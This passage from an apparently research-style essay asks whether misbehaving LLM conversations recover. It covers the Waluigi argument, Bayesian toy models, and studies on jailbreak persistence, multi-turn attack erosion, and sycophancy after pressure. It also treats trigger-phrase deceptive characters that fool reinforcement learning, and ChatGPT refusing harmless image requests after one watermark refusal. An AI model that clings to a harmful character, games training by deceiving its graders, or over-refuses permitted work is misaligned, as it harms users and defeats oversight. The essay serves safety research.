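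The capped conversations come closest to testing that, but imitation can also explain them. The researchers applied capping from the first turn, so the model never wrote the early, slightly worrying replies that it might later have copied. A more revealing experiment would let the conversation drift without capping, leave the drifted replies in the context, and cap only the last answer. If that answer were harmless, it would show that a visible pattern of misconduct was not enough to produce more of it. Researchers could also end a many-shot prompt with a yes-or-no question and read the projection just before the first word of the answer, before the model has written anything whose style could lower it.

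## Whether a misbehaving character is an absorbing state

A model that reads its own lapses may produce more of them, so a conversation that has gone wrong might never recover. Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a process can enter it but can't leave it. A much-discussed 2023 blog post used character inference to argue that bad characters are close to absorbing.

### The Waluigi argument

Cleo Nardo's post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) builds on the idea in *Simulators* that a language model plays characters. Nardo argues that describing a good character makes its opposite easier to bring out. Nardo calls the intended character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi, after the Nintendo hero and his crooked counterpart. For example, if a prompt sets up a chatbot that hates croissants, the chatbot's lines would suit a character who sincerely hates them, but also one who secretly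 loves them and hides it for fear of punishment.

Nardo gives several reasons for expecting the opposite character. People tend to write rules down where someone breaks them, so a rule in a text is a sign that a violation may follow. It takes a lot of information to specify a character but very little more to reverse all its traits. Stories that introduce a hero also tend to introduce a villain with the opposite traits.

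In the post's account, the model's replies at first come from a mixture of both characters. Good behavior never rules out the waluigi, because a waluigi that is pretending can say anything a luigi would. But a luigi would never openly rebel, so one rebellious line removes it from the mixture for good. Nardo therefore conjectures that waluigis are "attractor states" and that a long enough conversation will end in one.

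The evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became rude or hostile in some conversations in early 2023. In the examples Nardo cites, it never turned friendly again. But people collected those examples because the chatbot had misbehaved, and conversations in which it quickly recovered would have attracted less attention. Nardo also doubts that reinforcement learning can remove waluigis, because a deceptive one would give the answers that earn high scores.

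### A toy case

Readers of the post found a flaw in the argument. Suppose the good character always outputs A, the bad one outputs A or B with equal probability, and the model starts with even odds between them. Each A is twice as probable under the good character, so it halves the odds of the bad one. After n As, the probability of the bad character is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1/33 after five.

Every A makes the bad character less likely, which makes a B on the next turn less likely. Nardo treats the risk of a B as constant. If it stayed at its initial value of 1/4, a B would appear within 20 turns 99.7% of the time. Because the risk falls, the first B comes at turn one with probability 1/4, at turn two with probability 1/8 and at turn three with probability 1/16. Over all turns, these probabilities sum to 1/2, the prior probability of the bad character, so in the other half of conversations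 the model outputs A forever.

By the martingale property, an exact Bayesian reasoner's beliefs don't change, on average, when it reads its own output. It behaves as if it had drawn a character at the start and kept to it. If training had set the prior odds on the bad character at 1 to 10,000, only about one conversation in 10,000 would ever collapse in this way, no matter how long.

### If the good character can slip

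One B settles the matter in the toy case only because the good character never outputs one. Real assistants make mistakes. Suppose the good character misbehaves in a fraction g of its replies and the bad one in a larger fraction b. A lapse multiplies the odds on the bad character by b/g, and a good reply multiplies them by (1 − b)/(1 − g). Starting from even odds, the number of good replies that would exactly cancel one lapse is:

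n = log(b/g) / log[(1 − g)/(1 − b)]

Suppose the good character misbehaves in 5% of its replies and the bad one in half. One lapse then raises the odds that the character is the bad one from even to 10 to 1, and four good replies bring them back below even. The table shows what happens when both characters misbehave less often.

| Good character misbehaves | Bad character misbehaves | Odds on the bad character after one lapse | Good replies needed to bring the odds below even |
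|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 to 1 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 to 1 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 to 1 | 255 |

Nardo is right that the evidence is lopsided, and links this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much evidence an average reply gives for the character who is speaking. If the good character never slips, an average reply from the bad character gives infinite evidence, while one from the good character gives only 0.69 (the log of 2). If the good character slips 5% of the time, the figures are 0.83 and 0.49, so the evidence is still lopsided but no longer makes recovery impossible.

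A bad character that usually behaves well is hard to dislodge, because good replies are only weak evidence against it. In the last row, the model would need 255 good replies, more than most conversations contain. But even a model that fully believed in this character would misbehave in only one reply in a hundred. A more worrying character would behave normally on harmless requests and badly on harmful ones. Harmless conversation would then provide no evidence either way, and only refusals of harmful requests could restore the model's belief in the Assistant.

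The table's figures also hold only if the good replies appear. In the first row's case, the model mostly plays the bad character after a lapse, so it writes four good replies in a row only 13% of the time. Without outside intervention, an exact Bayesian reasoner with odds of 10 to 1 would end up permanently in the bad character in ten conversations out of eleven. Recovery is much more likely if something outside the model supplies good text or changes the subject of the requests.

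### Nardo's replies

In the comments, Nardo called the original argument "sloppy" and agreed that collapse is not inevitable, but defended parts of it. One defense was that models have a limited context window, so old evidence of good behavior eventually drops out. In the toy case, a model that sees only its last five outputs can never assign the bad character a probability below 1/33. B therefore has at least a 1-in-66 chance of appearing on every turn, and will eventually appear.

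However, the same model also recovers. Once it has output five As in a row, the last B is outside the window and the probability of the misbehaving character is back at 1/33. On average, the model takes 66 turns to produce a B and another 62 to output five As in a row, so it spends about half its time in each state, as the even prior would suggest. Because the window is limited, both collapse and recovery are certain to happen eventually. With a window of 50 outputs, each would take more than two quadrillion turns on average.

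Nardo also suggested that training has already removed bad characters of the half-and-half kind. Each one that remains would behave perfectly until its own trigger phrase appeared. Good behavior would then not lower their total probability, but it couldn't raise it either, and a collapse would depend on someone using the right phrase. This describes a jailbreak that relies on one trick request better than a gradual one.

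Nardo conceded that "attractor" may be the wrong word. Nardo meant that belief in the good character grows slowly and can be reversed, while belief in the bad one can jump to certainty in a single token and stay there. That holds only if the good character never misbehaves. Nardo called bad characters approximately absorbing, and added that a model can fall into other such states, like repeating one word endlessly.

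### What it would mean for a model to be stuck

Only the context can change a model's behavior during a conversation, so deleting the bad text is bound to restore the earlier behavior. A misbehaving state can therefore be absorbing only in the sense that nothing added to the conversation ends it. If good behavior returns after enough turns, recovery is slow but the state isn't absorbing. A model may also keep misbehaving just because the bad text is still there as evidence or as an example, in which case a suitable addition should be able to outweigh it.

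These possibilities can look alike over a few turns. Telling them apart requires following individual conversations after a lapse and changing what comes next.

### Recovery after a model has complied

The closest direct test treats a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models sequences of requests from two collections designed to test refusal, and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. They ordered the requests so that neighboring ones were similar in meaning. After a refusal, the next reply was a refusal about 90% of the time. After a reply that wasn't a refusal, the models complied again 67% of the time on one collection and 70% on the other. The complying state was therefore not absorbing, since the models left it about once every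 three turns.

Even these figures probably overstate how much the models' own history mattered, because two similar requests are likely to get the same kind of answer whether or not the first is in the model's context. Simhi and colleagues also tested shuffled requests, and in another experiment compared answers to the same question after different previous replies. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points more likely a model was to comply just after complying than just after refusing.

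| Arrangement of the requests | SORRY-Bench | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar requests in a row | 57 | 59 |
| Shuffled requests | 9 | 4 |
| Same question after different previous replies (Llama-3.1-8B only) | 17 | 5 |

So most of the apparent persistence seems to come from the similarity of the requests, and a smaller part from the model's earlier behavior. The last row covers one model and a small set of questions, so the proportions are rough. Every conversation also opened with a sample refusal, which biases the measurements toward refusing. And because the researchers identified refusals by key phrases, a reply counted as compliance may be harmless.

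Simhi and colleagues describe the persistence as a "geometric trap". In the models' activations, refusing and complying lie at a wide angle to each other, and across several kinds of behavior, a wider angle went with more persistence (a correlation of 0.78). But when they shuffled the requests, the persistence almost disappeared while the angle stayed about the same, so a wide angle isn't enough to produce persistence by itself. The most recent turn also had much more influence than turns two or three steps back, which fits the finding that a user's latest message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis.

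Recovery also occurs in larger commercial models. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) ran 4,000 short conversations with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In each one, a user described a serious illness, said they planned to treat it without a doctor and asked about medication, then sent two prewritten follow-up messages. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave guidance the user could act on. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26% at the first turn to 63% at the second, then fell to 53% at the third.

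Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 (about 20%) had a safe third reply, even though the user was still pursuing the same plan. Some of these recoveries may have occurred because the two follow-up questions took different forms and some were probably easier to refuse. Still, the recoveries show that misbehavior is not an absorbing state.

An earlier paper, *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao et al., 2025), tested whether models keep giving harmful answers after one successful jailbreak. It covered 15 models from 2023 and 2024, so its figures describe older systems. After a successful attack, the models gave harmful answers to related follow-up questions 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the attack, and to harmful questions on unrelated subjects 20% to 29% of the time.

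The gap suggests that the models had not simply become willing to help with anything. However, the unrelated questions followed both failed and successful attacks, while the related ones followed only successes, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. A related question also builds on an answer that is already in the context. Pattern imitation would make such a question easier to answer, and so would character inference, because a character who has just explained something would naturally elaborate on it.

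### Long conversations under constant pressure

Salmani and Lewis's long conversations look more like absorption, because safety kept falling and didn't recover. A second copy of each model played a user who pursued one harmful goal throughout. By the sixth reply (depth 11, counting both sides' messages), the share of safe replies had fallen to between 38% and 61%, depending on the model and the request. The often-quoted figure of about 45% comes from one set of Llama conversations.

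The later figures allow a rough test. If every safe conversation had the same risk of turning unsafe at each reply, and no unsafe conversation ever recovered, the decline over the first six replies would leave less than 1% of replies safe by the fifty-first. Salmani and Lewis measured 15% to 44%, so either many conversations returned to safety or some were much more resistant from the start. Averages for each depth can't distinguish these possibilities, but counting how often a safe reply followed an unsafe one in the same conversation could.

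They also had a classifier rate the simulated user's messages. It rated more of them as safe later in the conversations, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the replies depended on more than the explicit harmfulness of the latest message. But the researchers point out that a mild message, such as a request to continue, can serve the same harmful goal. The simulated user never gave up that goal, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does once the pressure stops.

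### False answers after the pressure stops

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, removed the pressure deliberately, though with factual errors instead of harmful requests. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections while a user insisted more and more firmly on a wrong answer. The user then asked the model to ignore all that and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman measured how much probability the model still gave to the wrong answer, compared with a fresh conversation:

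Δ = p(wrong answer after the reset) − p(wrong answer in a fresh conversation)

The average gap Δ was 0.303, so the wrong answer remained about 30 percentage points more likely than without the pressure. After neutral conversation of the same length, the gap was −0.007. Physicists call an effect that outlasts its cause hysteresis. The size of the gap varied a lot. On questions about common misconceptions, pressure raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the wrong answer from about 10% to 93%, and the reset brought it back to 11%. On harder questions, Mistral 7B's probability rose from 9% to 92% and fell only to 75% after the reset.

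Shnaidman then compared ways of repairing the conversation in 14 combinations of model and question set, and counted a combination as restored only if its answers closely matched those in a fresh conversation. Asking the model to ignore the pressure, having the user admit the mistake, and adding a system-level reset each restored two of the 14. Asking the model to check its own answer restored three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11, and removing the pressure restored all 14. The summaries worked here because they left out the user's insistence, but in long coding sessions automatic summaries did not reset drift.

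Complete recovery after deletion was expected, so the partial deletions are more informative. In five combinations with large gaps, the average gap was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the user's most insistent message, 0.28 without the two most insistent ones, and zero without any of them. This gradual decline looks more like the combined influence of the remaining text than a self-sustaining state caused by the pressure. A partial deletion should have made little difference to such a state.

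The model could also recover with the whole history in place. When Shnaidman added a block of trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, and the share of answers that followed the user's error fell from 41% to 4%. The evidence came from the answer key, so these results are an upper limit on what a real system could achieve. Still, the recovery rules out an absorbing state in these conversations.

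None of the three explanations easily fits all of these results. A model that had inferred an overly agreeable character should have changed its answer as soon as the user admitted the mistake, since an agreeable character would accept the correction too, but the recovery was usually incomplete. Imitation of the earlier answers explains the persistence better, but only if the model copies their content rather than their letters, because it kept to the wrong answer even when Shnaidman rearranged the answer letters. Attention decay doesn't easily account for the neutral conversations, which were just as long and did no damage, or for the position of the reset instruction, which came right before the final question. The history contained both the user's insistence and the model's replies, so the experiment can't show which had the lasting effect.

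### Refusals can persist too

According to the Waluigi argument, a model should slip out of good behavior easily but have difficulty leaving bad behavior. But a model can also stay cautious after the reason for caution has passed. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) began 30 conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1, by asking it to remove a watermark from a copyrighted photo, which it correctly refused to do. DeVilling then requested four unrelated images in each conversation, including one of a coffee cup on a table, and ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 requests. In ten conversations without the watermark request, it refused none of the 40 image requests.

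The refusals didn't become rarer during the longest conversation, which lasted about nine minutes, but ChatGPT wrote a short computer program on request in every conversation. DeVilling makes no claim about the cause, which may be software around the model that blocks image generation once triggered. If so, that software keeps a kind of memory outside the context, which could make a product's state absorbing until the user starts a new chat, even though the model's state isn't. The study covers one tester using one product on one day.

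Other refusals do give way. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models on requests that sounded harmful but came from users with innocent aims, who then explained themselves. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the rest. Developers would like refusal to last when a request really is dangerous. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats refusal mathematically as an absorbing state, from which a model should never go on to produce harmful content. This assumption describes what safety training ought to achieve, and the results on long conversations show that present models don't meet it.

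### Where models settle without a user

A related way to test Nardo's conjecture is to let models talk to each other and see where their conversations end up. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a vector representing its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies moved from a common starting region toward an end region typical of that model. By the paper's measure, the distance from each model's end region to the nearest other model's was greater than the region's width.

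The end regions stayed similar when the researchers repeated selected debates with new random seeds or removed the assigned sides, so they seem to reflect the model more than the setting. They differ in style, such as how much a model comments on the conversation itself, and nothing about them suggests a hidden malicious character. Ko and Geiping also recount an earlier Anthropic finding that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, at least 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. This is a strange way for conversations to end, but the models did not become the opposite of a friendly assistant.

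An attractor in this sense is also weaker than an absorbing state. When two different models debated, each tended to settle away from its usual region and closer to its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly shifted its partners toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to shift. A partner present from the start can therefore change where a model settles. The experiment doesn't show whether a partner could move a model after it has settled, which would be a closer parallel to recovery from a jailbreak.

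### What imitation and attention decay predict

If pattern imitation works like the averaging attention head in the toy model by Anil and colleagues, recovery should be as easy as decline. After m bad replies and n good ones, the bad replies make up m/(m + n) of the average. This share is below half whenever good replies outnumber bad ones, so one good reply cancels one bad one. In the character inference example with slips at 5%, canceling a bad reply takes almost four good ones, and in the cases where the bad character gives good replies more often, it takes dozens or hundreds.

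Researchers could place refusals after a run of harmful answers and count how many it takes to restore the original behavior. The refusals would have to respond to harmful requests, because harmless exchanges should have little effect under either explanation. In the many-shot study, the refusals came before the harmful demonstrations, so that test doesn't show how many are needed afterward.

The results so far somewhat favor the view that models imitate earlier text, especially recent text. In the study by Simhi and colleagues, the last reply mattered most, and its influence nearly vanished when the next request was about something else. An exact Bayesian who had concluded that the speaker was a villain would expect it to misbehave on other subjects too. This evidence isn't decisive, since a model that infers characters may still give more weight to recent text.

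As a conversation grows, attention decay weakens the influence of the system prompt, which makes recovery harder, but it should also weaken the influence of the model's earlier bad replies. On this account, a model that misbehaves and then spends a long time on harmless work should drift back to its trained default, so misbehavior would not be an absorbing state. Jamil and Schmitt used no system prompt of their own, so fading attention to such a prompt can't explain either the lapses or the recoveries they recorded.

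### Training a model to recover

One reader of Nardo's post suggested in 2023 that the problem would largely disappear if models learned from examples in which an assistant makes a small mistake and then corrects it. In the toy case, such examples would raise the good character's slip rate g, so a lapse would be weaker evidence against that character. They would also teach the model that the Assistant is a character who recovers from lapses.

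Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, trained models in much this way, within single answers. They used three open models that write out their reasoning before they respond. Such models often catch their own mistakes in mathematics, but they frequently carry on once an attack has turned their reasoning toward something harmful. During training, a second model marked the point where the reasoning became unsafe. The researchers saved the text up to that point, later had the model continue from it, and rewarded the model if it reached a safe answer. They also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

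The trained models returned to safe reasoning more often and resisted jailbreaks better, including kinds of attack not used in training. Whether a lapse persists therefore depends at least partly on training. Practicing on its own errors helped the model, because the prepared examples of unsafe reasoning used in earlier methods differed from what it would actually write. Conversations are a harder case because the user already has the harmful answer by the time the model recovers.
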